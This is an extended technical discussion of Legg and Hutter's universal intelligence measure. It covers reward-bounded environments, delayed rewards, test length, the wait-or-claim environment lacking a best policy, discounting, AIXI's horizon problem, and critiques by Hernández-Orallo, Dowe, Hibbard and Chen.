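A designer can also enforce the bound without checking the program, by placing a small second program, called a wrapper, between it and the agent. The wrapper starts with a budget of 1 and passes every observation on unchanged. When the inner program produces a reward, the wrapper passes on as much of it as the remaining budget allows and subtracts that amount from the budget. Once the budget reaches 0, the agent receives only rewards of 0. If the inner program produces 0.4 in every cycle, the agent receives 0.4, 0.4, 0.2 and then 0 forever.

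The total now stays within 1 for every agent and every chance outcome. The wrapper does not change environments that already respect the bound, so building it into the reference machine loses none of the environments in E. Every program that keeps producing output then yields a reward-bounded environment. The wrapper does not fix programs that get stuck in the middle of a cycle. Legg and Veness handle these by discarding any program that exceeds a limit on computing time.

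The wrapper enforces Legg and Hutter's stricter version, which only requires it to add up past rewards. The environment that gave a reward of 2 or 0 would give 1 or 0 instead, and its expected total would fall to 1/2. To enforce the expected-total version and leave this environment unchanged, a wrapper would have to average over chance outcomes for every possible course of action, and the number of histories to consider multiplies with each cycle.

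Cutting off rewards once they reach the bound can also ruin a good test. In the Two Coins Game, the first correct guess would use up the total reward allowed. With fair coins, any agent that keeps guessing is certain to be right eventually, so every such agent would have a value of 1. Starting the reward for a correct guess at 1/2 and halving it after each guess gives agents different values. Always guessing 1 then has a value of 1/2, and guessing at random has a value of 1/3.

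One drawback of rescaling every environment in this way is that it also changes those that already respected the bound. For example, if an environment gives a single reward of 1 in cycle 10, dividing by 2^10 reduces that reward to less than 0.001.

Building the cut-off into the reference machine also changes the weights. A very short program can give a reward of 1 in every cycle regardless of the agent's actions. The wrapper turns this program into an environment that gives 1 immediately and nothing afterwards, but that still has the large weight of a short program. Hernández-Orallo and Dowe describe almost the same environment, with a reward of 1 after the first action and 0 from then on, as one that satisfies the bound but is useless for comparing agents. The wrapper also can't fix programs that give too little reward, because it can only withhold rewards.

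## How long can an environment withhold payment?

A reward-bounded environment can withhold reward for any finite number of cycles. For example, the three-button game, in which a robot is rewarded for matching a ball, could start after a delay of N cycles. During the delay, the reward is 0 whatever the robot presses. The game then runs as usual, with 1/2 available for its first press. The total reward still can't exceed 1, so this environment belongs to E however large N is.

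The delay doesn't lower any agent's value either, because V is a plain sum of rewards. A robot that always matches the ball still has a value of 1, and one that always presses the first button still has 1/3. Hutter pointed out in 2006 that total reward doesn't depend on whether high rewards come early or late. Under geometric discounting with γ = 0.95, a delay of 1,000 cycles would multiply every value in the game by about 5 × 10^(-23). Without discounting, only the universal weight can reduce a delayed environment's influence on Υ.

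Hernández-Orallo and Dowe set a stricter condition but noticed that it still allows delays. They require environments to be reward-sensitive, meaning that from any point, different actions within the next n cycles can lead to different reward totals. This excludes an environment that gives a reward of 1 after the first action and nothing afterwards, but it does not in principle exclude one that gives 0 for thousands of actions before rewarding the agent. If n is 5,000, a game that starts after 4,000 cycles meets the condition, because the agent's choices begin to affect its rewards within 5,000 cycles. The condition keeps delays short only if n is small, and Legg and Hutter's bound has no such parameter.

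### What a delay costs

A program for a delayed environment needs a counter that returns 0 for N cycles, followed by the program for the original environment. This adds at most K(N) plus a small constant to the original program's length. The loss of weight therefore depends on how briefly a program can describe N, rather than directly on the size of N.

The number 10^(10^10) is a 1 followed by ten billion zeros. Written out in binary it has about 33 billion digits, but as a formula it needs only a few symbols. Suppose the reference machine has a notation for arithmetic that spends 4 bits on each symbol, finishes each number with an end marker and works out powers from right to left. Some delays then cost the following, apart from a constant that is the same in every row:

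| Delay in cycles | As the program writes it | Bits | Weight divided by about |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 10^6 | 20 | 1 million |
| 3,718,046,295 | 3718046295 | 44 | 18 trillion |
| 10^(10^10) | 10^10^10 | 36 | 69 billion |
| 9^(9^(9^9)) | 9^9^9^9 | 32 | 4 billion |

The number of digits in the last delay is itself a number with about 370 million digits, yet this delay reduces an environment's weight less than the patternless delay of 3.7 billion cycles does. Dividing a weight by 69 billion makes it small, but if weight fell in proportion to delay, the divisor in the third row would be 10^(10^10). Hutter also relied on the low complexity of some very large numbers in 2003. His example of a planning horizon was 2^(2^16), which has nearly 20,000 decimal digits.

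Hernández-Orallo and Dowe argue that postponing a large part of the reward generally takes a longer description than paying most of it early. This is true for typical delays, because most numbers have no description much shorter than their own digits. Hutter notes that 2^(-K(N)) is at most 1/N for most N. For a delay picked at random between one and two billion cycles, the environment's weight will almost certainly be around a billionth or less, up to a constant factor. The argument also holds for long delays taken together. The universal weights have a finite sum, so the share belonging to environments with delays longer than N approaches zero as N grows.

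The claim fails for delays with short descriptions. There are always longer delays of this kind, and their complexity does not rise steadily as they get longer. A fixed formula that lowers an environment's weight as its delay grows would underestimate the weight of environments with these delays by an enormous factor.

How much a delay in reward lowers an environment's weight also depends on the reference machine. Any ordinary machine can be modified to read one extra bit at the start of each program. If the bit is 1, the new machine runs the rest of the program as the old machine would. If the bit is 0, it first gives no reward for 10^(10^10) cycles and then does the same. The delay no longer requires a longer program, so it doesn't lower an environment's weight. About half of the total weight then belongs to environments that give no reward within the length of any feasible test. The machine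 is contrived, but the definition of Υ allows it.

### How long a test would have to run

Even an examiner who had unlimited computing power, knew every universal weight exactly and could run an agent in all environments at once would have to stop after some number of cycles, T. The score would be too low by whatever reward was still to come, so the examiner would want to choose T to make this error acceptably small.

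Discounting makes the choice easy, because the discount factors limit how much late rewards can add. For geometric discounting, *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* gives the number of cycles as log ε / log γ, rounded up, where ε is the share of weight the examiner is willing to miss. Slower discounts need longer tests:

| Factor for the reward in cycle k | Weight left after T cycles | T for 0.01 | T for one in a million |
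|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95^k, as a share of the total | 0.95^T | 90 | 270 |
| 1/(k(k+1)) | 1/(T+1) | 99 | about 1 million |
| 1/(k ln² k) | about 1/ln T | about 10^43 | about 10^434,000 |
| 2^(-K(k)) | no computable formula | no general rule | no general rule |

The third discount, from Hutter's 2006 paper, has an effective horizon that grows as the square of the agent's age. No one could run a test for 10^43 cycles, but a short calculation gives that number. No such calculation exists for the universal discount in the last row, because its horizon grows faster than any computable function.

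The same is true of Υ, even though Υ has no explicit discount. Suppose there were a rule, in the form of a program, that took a whole number n and returned a test length T(n) long enough that the missing reward would add less than 2^(-n) to any agent's score. The rule itself could then serve as part of an environment:

1. The environment runs the rule on some chosen n to obtain T(n).
2. It gives a reward of 0 for T(n) cycles.
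3. It then gives a single reward of 1, whatever the agent does, and nothing afterwards.

A program for this environment contains the rule, some fixed instructions and the number n. As in the earlier proof that Υ can be infinite, the environment's weight is therefore at least 2^(-c)/n², where the constant c covers everything except n.

Every agent has a value of 1 in this environment, but all of the reward comes after the test has ended. The test therefore misses at least 2^(-c)/n² of every agent's score. For the rule to be correct, this amount must be below 2^(-n). But 2^n grows much faster than n², so the rule fails once n is large enough. If c is 40, it fails at n = 52 and every larger n.

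The constant c includes the length of the rule, so a longer rule can be correct down to a finer accuracy. But a rule that is correct down to 2^(-n) must be roughly n bits long. An examiner could in principle store the correct test lengths for a few coarse accuracies, but no finite program can produce the correct lengths for every accuracy.

The total weight of environments that give no reward in the first T cycles but can give some later shrinks slowly as T grows, and two results about Kolmogorov complexity show more fully how slowly. This total excludes environments that never give reward, which keep their weight forever but add nothing to any agent's score. For each delay N there is an environment whose weight is at least a constant times 2^(-K(N)), so the total is at least a constant times the sum of 2^(-K(N)) over all N from T onwards.

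*Prefix and plain Kolmogorov complexity characterizations of 2-randomness* (2013) compares the sum of 2^(-K(N)) with other infinite series. If a program can compute the terms of a series with a finite sum, then the remainder of that series after T terms is at most a constant times the remainder of the sum of 2^(-K(N)). The weight of late payers therefore shrinks more slowly than any computable function that decreases steadily towards zero, and it eventually exceeds 1/T, 1/log T and even 1/log log log T.

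*Busy beavers and Kolmogorov complexity* (2017) considers the reverse question of how large N must be before the remaining sum drops below 2^(-n). The answer grows faster than any computable function of n. So does the largest number that a program of at most n bits can describe. Here, that number is roughly the longest delay that n bits can specify. A machine that could tell which programs eventually finish could compute both quantities, so the examiner's difficulty has the same source as the difficulty of checking whether an environment respects the bound.

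These quantities are related to the Busy Beaver function, and settling for a rougher estimate doesn't help much with functions of this kind. According to *Bounds on the rates of growth and convergence of all physical processes* (2024), computable functions grow more slowly than the logarithm of the Busy Beaver function, the logarithm of that logarithm, and so on for any number of steps. An examiner couldn't compute an upper limit on even the number of digits in the required test length, because that would also give a computable upper limit on the length itself.

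On a simple reference machine, long delays may carry so little total weight that a short test still gets the first few decimal places of the score right. But the examiner has no general method for finding out how many places are correct.

### Waiting and planning

Legg and Hutter would not want to exclude long delays, since an upper limit on delay would bring back a form of the fixed horizon they rejected. They can also reply that the examiner's problem concerns tests, whereas Υ is a definition. They argue that when a concept is hard to measure, researchers should look for better tests rather than change the definition.

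Many environments that delay rewards don't test the ability to plan for them, though such planning is surely part of intelligence. In the delayed three-button game, nothing the robot does in the first N cycles affects its later rewards. A robot that considers only its next reward does as well as one that looks a million cycles ahead, provided both are still working when the game begins and then match the ball.

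Planning matters when early actions affect later rewards. Suppose an environment gives no reward for 1,000 cycles and then rewards only agents that chose the action "plant" at least once during that time. Even an agent with excellent foresight may miss the chance, because it has never seen a reward and gets no second attempt. It can do better than chance only if the observations contain some hint, or if the simplest explanation of what it has seen suggests planting. Legg and Hutter's playground slide is a better test of planning, since the agent can climb, collect the larger reward and learn from the experience.

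Long delays also fit badly with Legg and Hutter's view that intelligence is the ability to learn as quickly as the problem allows. They reason that solving a hard problem at once is mostly a matter of experience, while solving it in the very long run might require little intelligence, because an agent could simply try a vast number of solutions. Suppose that an environment's observations reveal after every press which button was correct, but that rewards start only after a million cycles. An agent that works out the pattern in ten cycles will have the same value as one that needs 900,000, whereas rewards from the first cycle would have given the faster learner an advantage.

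If an environment gives its first reward in cycle 1,001, an examiner who stops after 1,000 cycles will record a total of 0 for both AIXI and a random agent. The examiner can't tell from a total of 0 whether an agent has failed, the rewards have yet to begin, or the environment never gives any. No general method can distinguish the last two cases, because an environment can wait for some program to finish before it gives a reward. The examiner therefore can't simply exclude the environments that never give rewards.

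Hernández-Orallo and Dowe wanted a test that an examiner could interrupt at any time, with a better estimate the longer it ran. An environment that delays rewards gives no information until they begin. They also had living examinees in mind, and thought it more natural to spread rewards over an agent's whole life to hold its attention. A chimpanzee that received no banana for its first thousand presses would probably stop pressing, and its later score of 0 would be weak evidence of whether it could have matched the ball.

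Mortality raises a similar difficulty. A person who took one action per second for 80 years, without sleep, would complete about 2.5 billion cycles. If an environment withheld reward for longer than that, the person's total reward would be 0, however intelligent they were. For agents that can die or wear out, Υ therefore measures lifespan as well as intelligence. Legg and Hutter's formal agents never die, but the measure is supposed to apply to people and animals too.

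Delayed reward is therefore easier to defend in a definition of an ideal than in a measure of actual agents. Even in the definition, the argument from planning justifies a delay only if the agent's early choices affect the later reward, whereas the bound allows the delay either way.

### The marshmallow objection

Some critics think reward-based definitions have the opposite fault and undervalue patience. In *On the universal definition of intelligence*, Chen (2026) uses the Stanford marshmallow experiment, in which children could get more marshmallows by waiting. People usually regard waiting for the larger reward as the more intelligent choice. Chen argues that defining intelligence as maximising external reward overvalues greedy agents, because they maximise their reward at every stage.

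A small environment shows which measures have this fault. Suppose an agent can eat a marshmallow in cycle 1, which earns a reward of 1/4 in cycle 2 and ends all further payment, or leave it alone and receive 1/2 in cycle 20. An examiner who stops after 10 cycles gives the eater 1/4 and the waiter 0, as Chen predicts. Steep discounting also favours the eater. With γ = 0.95, the discounted rewards are about 0.23 for the eater and 0.18 for the waiter, before dividing by the sum of the factors. With γ = 0.99, they are about 0.25 and 0.41, which favours the waiter. Without discounting, V is 1/4 for the eater and 1/2 for the waiter.

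Chen's argument is therefore correct for measures that check rewards at each stage, stop early or discount steeply, but it doesn't apply to V. Chen aims it mainly at the proposal by David Silver and colleagues that reward maximisation is enough to explain intelligence. Chen discusses Legg and Hutter separately, under the heading of adaptation to an environment, and objects that judging agents by how well they adapt puts too much emphasis on reacting to present conditions and too little on anticipating the future. That may be a fair objection to the word "adaptation", but in the formula a reward in cycle 20 counts exactly as much as one in cycle 2.

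A weaker version of the complaint does apply to Υ as a whole. Environments that reward eating at once generally have shorter descriptions, so they may outweigh those that reward waiting. But patience should not always be rewarded. If the marshmallow disappears after cycle 5 and nothing replaces it, an agent that waits gets nothing. An agent therefore needs some way to tell whether waiting will bring more. The children in the experiment knew that it would, but an agent without language would have to infer it.

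Chen anticipates that a defender might count rewards only after the outcome, and replies that the examiner then can't distinguish foresight from luck. An agent that never acts would also receive the 1/2 in cycle 20. Legg and Hutter discuss a similar case, in which a questioner lays out twenty 10-dollar notes, points to each in turn and asks "Yes or No?" Answering "Yes" wins the note, so after a few rounds any sensible player keeps saying it. But the questioner will shoot anyone who says "Yes" in the 13th round. A player not intelligent enough to notice the pattern might say "No" and survive by "dumb luck".

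Their answer is that a measure must reward sound reasoning on average, even if such reasoning sometimes leads to failure. The agent that never acts does well with the first marshmallow and gets nothing when the marshmallow disappears, and a sum over many environments includes both results. This is a good answer for Υ, which covers every environment in E, but weaker for a test that samples only a few.

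Chen prefers frequent measurement for this reason, and compares it to choosing an investment adviser. People would rather trust an adviser who produces steady returns over short periods than one whose results swing widely, even if the second is ahead at some point. A single reward at the end provides only one piece of evidence about the agent, while a long series of small rewards provides many. Averaging can separate foresight from luck only if the examiner observes enough rewards, and the examiner observes none if the test ends before a delayed environment starts giving them.

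## Does a best agent exist if payment can always be put off?

In some reward-bounded environments, the agent can choose how long to wait for its reward. Such an environment may have no best policy, even for an agent that knows all the rules.

Suppose an agent has two actions, wait and claim. Waiting earns nothing. The first claim earns a reward of 1 − 1/n, where n is the number of the cycle, and no reward follows it. Claiming first in cycle 2 earns 1/2, while claiming first in cycle 1,000 earns 0.999. The total never exceeds 1, so the environment belongs to E. A short program can compute the environment, so its weight need not be small.

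No agent is best, because another agent always earns more. If an agent claims in cycle n, one that claims a cycle later earns 1/(n(n+1)) more. An agent that never claims earns 0, so any agent that claims after cycle 1 beats it. Choosing the cycle at random doesn't help, because the value is then an average of numbers below 1. The values therefore have a least upper bound of 1 but no maximum.

This example uses infinitely many different rewards, but Legg and Hutter's formal setup has a finite set of perceptions. With a finite set of rewards, an environment that involves no chance has a best policy, because only finitely many totals are possible within the bound and one of them is the largest. An environment that involves chance may still have no best policy. If a claim in cycle n earns a reward of 1 with probability 1 − 1/n and 0 otherwise, the only rewards are 0 and 1, the total still never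 exceeds 1, and every agent has the same value as before.

### Why the maximum disappears

An agent that waits forever and one that claims in cycle 1,000,000 act identically for 999,999 cycles, but the first has value 0 and the second has value 0.999999. When V is an undiscounted sum, two policies can agree for any finite number of cycles and still differ greatly in value.

Discounting rules this out. If two policies agree for the first k cycles, their discounted values differ by at most the share of the discount weight that remains after cycle k. Leike and Hutter use this result in their paper on universal priors. With γ = 0.95, the values of two policies that agree for 90 cycles differ by at most about 0.01 in any environment.

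A best policy must therefore exist under discounting. We can choose a series of policies whose values climb towards the least upper bound. There are only finitely many possible first actions, so infinitely many of these policies share one. Of those, infinitely many also respond in the same way to everything they might perceive next, and so on for each later cycle. The shared choices form a limit policy, which agrees with some policies far along the series for as many cycles as we like. Under discounting, policies that agree for long enough have nearly equal values, so the limit policy's value equals the least upper bound.

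In the wait-or-claim environment, the series could be "claim in cycle 2", "claim in cycle 3" and so on. The same procedure selects waiting in the first cycle and then in every later one. The values of the policies in the series rise towards 1, but the limit policy never claims, so its value is 0.

*General Time Consistent Discounting* (Lattimore and Hutter, 2013) proves a general theorem by an argument of this kind. The theorem assumes finitely many actions and observations, rewards between 0 and 1, and that the most reward any policy can expect to collect after cycle t shrinks to 0 as t grows. Discount factors with a finite sum guarantee this last condition in every environment. Without discounting, it is an extra restriction on the environment. The alternation game meets it, because the rewards available after cycle t add up to at most 2^(-t). A game that starts after a billion cycles and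 then halves its rewards also meets it, so a long fixed delay does not violate the condition. Wait-or-claim fails it, because an agent can always put off claiming a reward of almost 1 until after cycle t.

The condition must hold for all policies together. An earlier version of the paper, *Time Consistent Discounting* (Lattimore and Hutter, 2011), required only that each policy's own remaining reward shrink to 0. Every policy in the wait-or-claim environment satisfies that requirement, yet none is best, so the theorem as stated in 2011 is false.

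### What a discount or a deadline costs

With geometric discounting, waiting another cycle is worthwhile only while n is below 1/√(1−γ). With a fixed lifetime, the agent should claim in its last cycle. Both rules give the environment a best policy, but the policy depends on the rule:

| How the agent counts reward | Best cycle to claim | Reward before discounting |
|---|---|---|
| Geometric, γ = 0.95 | 5 | 0.80 |
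| Geometric, γ = 0.99 | 10 or 11 | 0.90 or 0.91 |
| Geometric, γ = 0.999 | 32 | 0.97 |
| Near-harmonic, 1/(n(n+1)) | 2 | 0.50 |
| Lifetime of 100 cycles | 100 | 0.99 |
| No discount and no deadline | none | any value below 1 |

If γ is the real probability of surviving each cycle, claiming in cycle 5 is sensible. Otherwise the agent gives up a fifth of the available reward because of the value someone chose for γ. Moving γ closer to 1 reduces this loss but postpones the claim, and in the limit the agent never claims. A fixed lifetime has to be known in advance, and rewards after it don't count. Lattimore and Hutter add that a fixed lifetime makes questions about an agent's behaviour in the very long run meaningless.

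A deadline that moves with the agent doesn't solve the problem. Lattimore and Hutter show this with almost the same environment, in which a claim earns 1/2 in the first cycle, 2/3 in the second and 3/4 in the third. In each cycle, their agent counts only the current reward and the next one. In cycle 1 it plans to claim in cycle 2 for 2/3, but in cycle 2 it prefers to wait for 3/4. The same thing happens in every later cycle, so the agent never claims, even though it has a best plan each time.

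An agent that foresees these changes of mind can do better. It should wait if it expects to claim in the next cycle, and otherwise claim now, because anything later is too far ahead to count. Only two plans follow this rule consistently. The agent is either ready to claim in every odd cycle, which earns 1/2, or in every even cycle, which earns 2/3.

An agent that looks only a fixed number of cycles ahead loses little if it also discounts future rewards. If γ = 0.95 and the agent looks 100 cycles ahead, Lattimore and Hutter's bound limits the loss from changing plans to about 0.6% of the largest possible discounted reward. *Generalised Discount Functions* (2017) tested several discounting rules on AIXIjs, a platform for simulating agents of this kind. In a simple environment that the agent already knew, its behaviour under geometric, hyperbolic and power discounting matched the theory.

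### The horizon problem in AIXI

When Hutter set out the theory of AIXI in 2003, he gave the agent a large but finite lifetime m, mainly because the limit as m goes to infinity might not exist. He thought the only significant arbitrary choice in AIXI was how far ahead the agent should look.

Hutter also proposed a rule that doesn't need a fixed lifetime. For each m, the rule finds the best next action for an agent that lives m cycles, then chooses an action that is best for arbitrarily large m. Since there are finitely many actions, at least one always qualifies, so the rule is well defined. But in the wait-or-claim environment, waiting is the best action for every lifetime that extends beyond the current cycle, so the agent waits forever, which is the worst possible result.

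In Hutter's example, an agent can take n² days of holiday after working for n days in a row. Each day of work earns a reward of 0 and each day of holiday earns 1. With a lifetime of 110 days, the agent should work for 10 days and then take 100 days off, for a total reward of 100. Repeatedly working for 2 days and taking 4 off would earn 72. The longer the lifetime, the longer the agent should work before its holiday, so with an unlimited lifetime it works forever and earns nothing.

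Even an agent that knows the environment fails this way, so Hutter does not regard the problem as specific to AIXI. AIXI would probably fail too once it had worked out the rule. The holiday example has no limit on total reward, but wait-or-claim shows that agents can also postpone earning forever under Legg and Hutter's bound. Hutter was unsure whether the horizon would be a central problem or would matter little as long as it was long and simple to describe. He supposed that an unlimited horizon would still work in a broad class of environments, but had no proof.

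### Does AIXI attain the maximum of Υ?

Legg and Hutter define the upper limit of universal intelligence as the maximum of Υ over all agents, and state that AIXI attains it. They reason that a perfect agent would always choose the action with the greatest expected future reward. Wait-or-claim shows that this reasoning can fail without discounting. In every cycle, claiming yields 1 − 1/n, while waiting keeps rewards arbitrarily close to 1 available. Waiting therefore always looks better, but an agent that always waits earns 0.

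Υ may have a maximum even if one environment has none, because other environments can penalize delay. Suppose wait-or-claim has a weight of 1/2, and a version in which the offer expires without notice after cycle 10 has a weight of 1/4. If only these two count, a claim in cycle 10 scores 3/4 × 0.9 = 0.675, and any later claim scores less than 1/2. Claiming in cycle 10 is therefore the best policy for the pair, although wait-or-claim alone has no best policy. E contains infinitely many environments that punish delay and infinitely many that reward it, and their weights depend on the reference machine.

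AIXI provably maximises a discounted version of Υ if it uses the same discount and reference machine as the measure. Leike and Hutter use discount factors with a finite sum, so a best policy exists for every environment and for the weighted combination of all of them. AIXI is a best policy for that combination. If AIXI instead has a lifetime of m cycles, it maximises a score that stops counting after cycle m. Neither result shows that AIXI maximises Legg and Hutter's undiscounted Υ.

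Even with discounting, AIXI has two definitions, which differ when an environment can end. *On the Computability of AIXI* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) describes a choice between a reward of 1, after which the environment ends, and a tiny reward, after which it continues forever with no further reward. Hutter's older definition for an unlimited horizon counts rewards only in futures that never end, so an agent defined this way takes the tiny reward. Under the newer definition, which counts every reward the agent receives, it takes the 1. The proof that AIXI attains the maximum of the discounted Υ uses the newer definition.

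The newer definition is also easier to approximate. For any margin, a program can keep revising its guess at a policy within that margin of the best. Each choice of action eventually stops changing, although nobody can tell when it has. Under the older definition with discounting, for some reference machines, no program can do this once the margin is small enough.

AIXI could be defined as the agent with the highest score on the undiscounted Υ. Legg and Hutter's statement would then be true by definition if such an agent existed, but their 2007 paper doesn't prove that one does. Lattimore and Hutter's theorem doesn't prove this either, because its condition fails for the undiscounted Υ. Wait-or-claim has some positive weight w in Υ, so an agent can always leave almost w of its expected reward until after any given cycle. But a maximum can exist even when the condition fails, as the pair of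 environments above shows. These results therefore leave open whether the undiscounted Υ has a maximum.

Υ would have a maximum if E were restricted further, to environments that meet Lattimore and Hutter's condition. A finite number of environments carry nearly all the weight, and under this condition little reward would remain in any of them after some cycle. Policies that agreed up to that cycle would have nearly equal scores, so the argument from a series of policies to a limit policy would work. The bound on total reward alone doesn't guarantee a maximum.

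Υ can rank agents even if no best agent exists. The scores have a least upper bound, and agents can score arbitrarily close to it.

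## Why do the first actions often decide the score?

An environment that can never give more than 1 in total reward can give a reward of 0.01 or more in at most 100 cycles, and 0.001 or more in at most 1,000. Because the interaction never ends, the rewards in every reward-bounded environment must eventually dwindle. In many environments they dwindle within a few cycles, so an agent's first actions determine almost all of its value.

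Suppose that a guessing game rewards each correct guess, and that a perfect player would earn a total of 1. Four possible schedules divide that total as follows:

| Reward for the kth guess | First guess | Left after 10 guesses | Left after 20 | Left after 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2^(-k) | 50% | 0.1% | 0.0001% | practically 0 |
| proportional to 1/k² | 61% | 5.8% | 3.0% | 0.06% |
| proportional to 1/((k+1) ln²(k+1)) | 49% | 19% | 15% | 7% |
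| 1/1,000 for 1,000 guesses | 0.1% | 99% | 98% | 0 |

When rewards halve with each guess, as in Legg and Hutter's examples, the first 10 guesses carry about 99.9% of the total reward, and an agent that gets its first 20 guesses wrong can earn at most about a millionth of it. Under the 1/k² schedule, that agent can earn about 30,000 times as much, although the first guess still carries more than half the total. The third schedule is a version of the slowest one in Hutter's table of discounts, and even there the first guess carries about half.

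Suppose the guesses are now answers to yes-or-no questions, and the rule takes 20 answers to work out. A learner guesses at random for 20 questions and then answers perfectly. Its value is 0.99 under the flat schedule, about 0.515 under 1/k², and 0.5000005 under halving rewards. An agent that always guesses at random has a value of 0.5 under every schedule. Hernández-Orallo and Dowe describe the same effect: a very intelligent agent may score like a random one because most of the reward has been given out before it finds the pattern.

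Random variation can easily hide such a small difference. In a single run with halving rewards, the random agent's total is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, because its right and wrong answers act as the binary digits of the total. An examiner testing the two agents in separate runs would need about three trillion runs of each before the expected gap between their averages reached twice its standard error. With the flat schedule, one run of each would almost certainly be enough.

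Legg met a similar difficulty when he and Joel Veness turned the measure into a test. In *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, they decided against geometric discounting because it uses computing time inefficiently. It gives the least weight to the later cycles, when an agent has probably learnt the most.

### Rewards for blind guesses

The environment that gives a reward of 1 after the first action and nothing afterwards satisfies the bound, but it gives every agent the same value. If it instead gives the reward only when the first action is "left", agents get different values, but the difference is misleading because it comes from a single guess they make before they have any experience.

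A mirror-image environment rewards "right" instead. If the two environments have equal weights, going left and going right add the same amount to Υ. If the weights differ, the better choice is the one rewarded in the environment with the shorter description on the reference machine. Either way, the pair measures how well an agent's first guess matches the reference machine's weighting, not how well the agent learns.

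Hernández-Orallo and Dowe's reward-sensitive condition requires that the agent always be able to affect its future rewards, so it excludes both environments. But it doesn't stop rewards from shrinking. The three-button game meets the condition's strictest form, in which every press can affect the rewards, even though the presses after the tenth account for only 0.1% of the reward.

Hernández-Orallo and Dowe mention that a stricter condition could set a minimum size for the difference in reward. No reward-bounded environment could satisfy it forever. If one course of action always earned the agent at least 0.01 more than another, the agent could keep choosing it, and its total reward would pass the limit of 1 after about 100 rounds.

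In *Distribution of Environments in Formal Measures of Intelligence* (2008), Bill Hibbard objects that lucky early actions in simple environments may count for more than good choices in very difficult ones. With the weights from the earlier invented examples, a lucky first guess in a 5-bit environment with halving rewards adds half of 1/32, or 1/64, to an agent's score. Perfect play in a 10-bit environment adds at most 1/1,024, a sixteenth as much.

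Hibbard also argues that harder environments take longer to learn. If every environment used the same time weights, even the best agents would earn almost nothing in sufficiently complex ones, so he suggests giving different environments different time weights. The bound already permits this, since each environment has its own schedule. However, the measure doesn't ensure that hard problems get slow schedules. E contains the same hard game with halving rewards and with flat ones, and the halving version may well have the larger weight.

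Hibbard writes in *Measuring Agent Intelligence via Hierarchies of Environments* that the measure gives agents "no time to learn". Counting rewards from the first cycle is not a problem for AIXI, which acts optimally from the start if it uses the same reference machine as the measure, but AIXI is uncomputable. Hibbard points out that people get time to learn before anyone judges their intelligence.

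Hibbard instead measures intelligence with a prediction game. An agent passes an environment if, after some point, it predicts every digit correctly, however many mistakes it made before. Its intelligence is the highest level m at which it passes every environment. For agents and environments with finitely many internal states, he also reports t, the number of steps the agent needed. The pair (m, t) gives eventual ability and learning speed separately, whereas V combines them in one number.

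### When exploring doesn't pay

Hernández-Orallo calls the first actions "astronomically more important than the rest" in the overwhelming majority of reward-bounded environments. The agent is usually still exploring when it takes these actions, so the measure gives the most weight to the time when even a good agent knows the least.

Halving rewards also affect how an agent should behave, because the reward available in any cycle equals all the reward available afterwards. Suppose an agent already earns a fraction f of the available reward and could give up one cycle's reward to learn how to earn everything from then on. It would lose f times the reward available in that cycle and gain at most 1 − f times the same amount, so exploring is worthwhile only if f is below one half. An agent that earns 90% of the available reward should never give up a cycle to learn how to earn the other 10%.

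With rewards of 1/(k(k+1)), the total reward available after cycle k is k times the reward available in cycle k. The same agent, earning 90%, would break even by exploring in cycle 9 and should explore if it gets the chance in cycle 10 or later.

The calculation supports Hernández-Orallo and Dowe's prediction that agents will hurry to collect rewards before they run out. If the reward schedule is steep enough, hurrying is the optimal policy. Hernández-Orallo expects a similar effect in children and chimpanzees. If every reward is positive, the subject will try to accumulate as many as possible and will tend to act fast but rashly. Hutter had remarked that immortal agents are lazy because they can always put off earning. Hernández-Orallo answers that cumulative positive rewards make agents "hyperactive". Both can happen under the bound, since agents have an incentive to delay endlessly in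 wait-or-claim and to rush when rewards halve.

Hernández-Orallo accepts that slower schedules reduce the problem, but he argues that some opening stretch, whether of dozens or millions of actions, will still account for most of the reward. He supports this with a theorem from Hutter's 2006 paper. An agent's long-run average reward equals its discounted value whenever both limits exist, but only if the discounted value starts from a later and later cycle, so that the opening actions no longer count.

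Hernández-Orallo also compares several ways of adding up rewards by asking the same twelve questions about each. For a plain total, the bound changes two answers. The total now stays within a limit however long the test runs, but the first interactions and later ones no longer count equally.

### Scores that depend on the length of the test

Rewards under the bound are never negative, so an agent's running total can never fall. In the three-button game, a random agent's expected total is 1/6 after one press, 1/4 after two and almost 1/3 after ten, even though it has become no better at matching the ball. Hernández-Orallo and Dowe find this counterintuitive, because a random agent should get the same score however long the test lasts. An intelligent agent should pull further ahead of a random one as it gains experience.

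The problem is worse if the examiner limits the time instead of the number of actions. Hernández-Orallo describes a robot that always presses the same button, three times a second, and is right half the time. A second robot presses at random, ten times a second, and is right a third of the time. If each correct press earns 0.1, the first robot's expected total after 30 seconds is 4.5 and the second's is 10.

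That example has no limit on total reward. If the reward halved with each press, the random robot could never expect more than 1/3, however fast it pressed. But the bound would also allow a thousandth of a point for each correct press among the first 1,000. The random robot would then still win, with an expected 0.1 after 30 seconds against the other's 0.045. Spreading the reward over more cycles gives more credit for learning, but it also makes the score depend more on how many cycles fit into the test.

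Dividing the total reward by the number of cycles doesn't solve this. The total is at most 1, so the average after n cycles is at most 1/n and tends to 0 for every agent. The average is still usable for two agents that have completed the same number of cycles, because it ranks them as their totals do. When the numbers differ, it can rank a worse agent higher. A robot that matches the ball perfectly for 1,000 presses averages about 0.001, while one that presses at random for ten has an expected average of about 0.033.

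Hernández-Orallo and Dowe consider multiplying each total by a correction that falls with the number of cycles and rises with the environment's complexity. They doubt that the right correction would be easy to find, since it would vary between environments, and they expect endless argument over it. They conclude that the bound must be dropped, and turn to balanced environments, in which a random agent's expected reward is 0. Υ avoids the problem only because it counts every agent's rewards over all cycles, which no test can do.

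### No common clock

Even if an environment withholds reward for an enormous number of cycles, the first actions after rewards become available can still decide most of the score, because each environment sets its own timing for rewards. If the three-button game starts after a delay of N cycles, the first ten presses of the game still carry 99.9% of the reward.

A delay can give the agent the learning time that Hibbard asks for if the observations show which button was correct. If they show nothing useful, the agent is still guessing when the largest rewards arrive.

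If every environment uses the same discount, the same period decides the score in all of them. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* concludes that an agent could therefore do well on a discounted version of the measure by memorising what AIXI would do for the first k cycles, where k is large enough that later rewards hardly count.

An agent can also score well under the bound by memorising. Suppose a look-up table copies a strong agent for k cycles and then acts at random. It earns everything the strong agent would have earned in those cycles, and its later actions can't reduce that total because rewards are never negative. Any shortfall in its score therefore shrinks to 0 as k grows, so a long enough finite opening earns almost all of any agent's score. But no program can calculate how long the opening must be for every level of accuracy, just as no program can calculate how long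 a test must run. Legg and Hutter would not object to the table, since they don't care whether success comes from a clever algorithm or an absurdly large list of precomputed answers.

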